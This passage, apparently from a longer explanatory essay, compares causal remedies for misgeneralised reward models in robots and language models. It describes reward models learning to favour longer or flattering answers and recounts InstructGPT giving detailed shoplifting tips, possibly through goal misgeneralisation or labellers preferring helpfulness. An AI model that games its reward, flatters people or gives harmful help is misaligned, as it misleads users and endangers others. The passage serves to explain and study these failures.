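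The remedies for language models resemble those for robots. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides earlier causal methods into those that weaken the influence of irrelevant features and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. Removing the distractor features from Reacher is an example of the first kind, and giving the scratching task's reward network an indicator for a valid scratch is roughly an example of the second.

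An engineer can remove joint speed from a robot's list of inputs, but can't remove length from a language reward model's input, because the model takes the whole text as input. However, it is easy to change an answer's length without changing its content. Changing one feature at a time is harder with a robot, because its joint angles and spoon position are physically linked, so changing one usually changes the other.

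The source of the error is also harder to find in a language model. In the feeding task, the labels came from a formula that contained no joint angles, so any reward for a joint angle had to come from the fitting of the reward model. With a language model, the people who compare answers may themselves choose the longer or more flattering one, in which case the reward model has learned their choices correctly.

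Shah and colleagues ran into this difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed tips. The model may have learned from harmless questions to be informative and carried this over to a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong.
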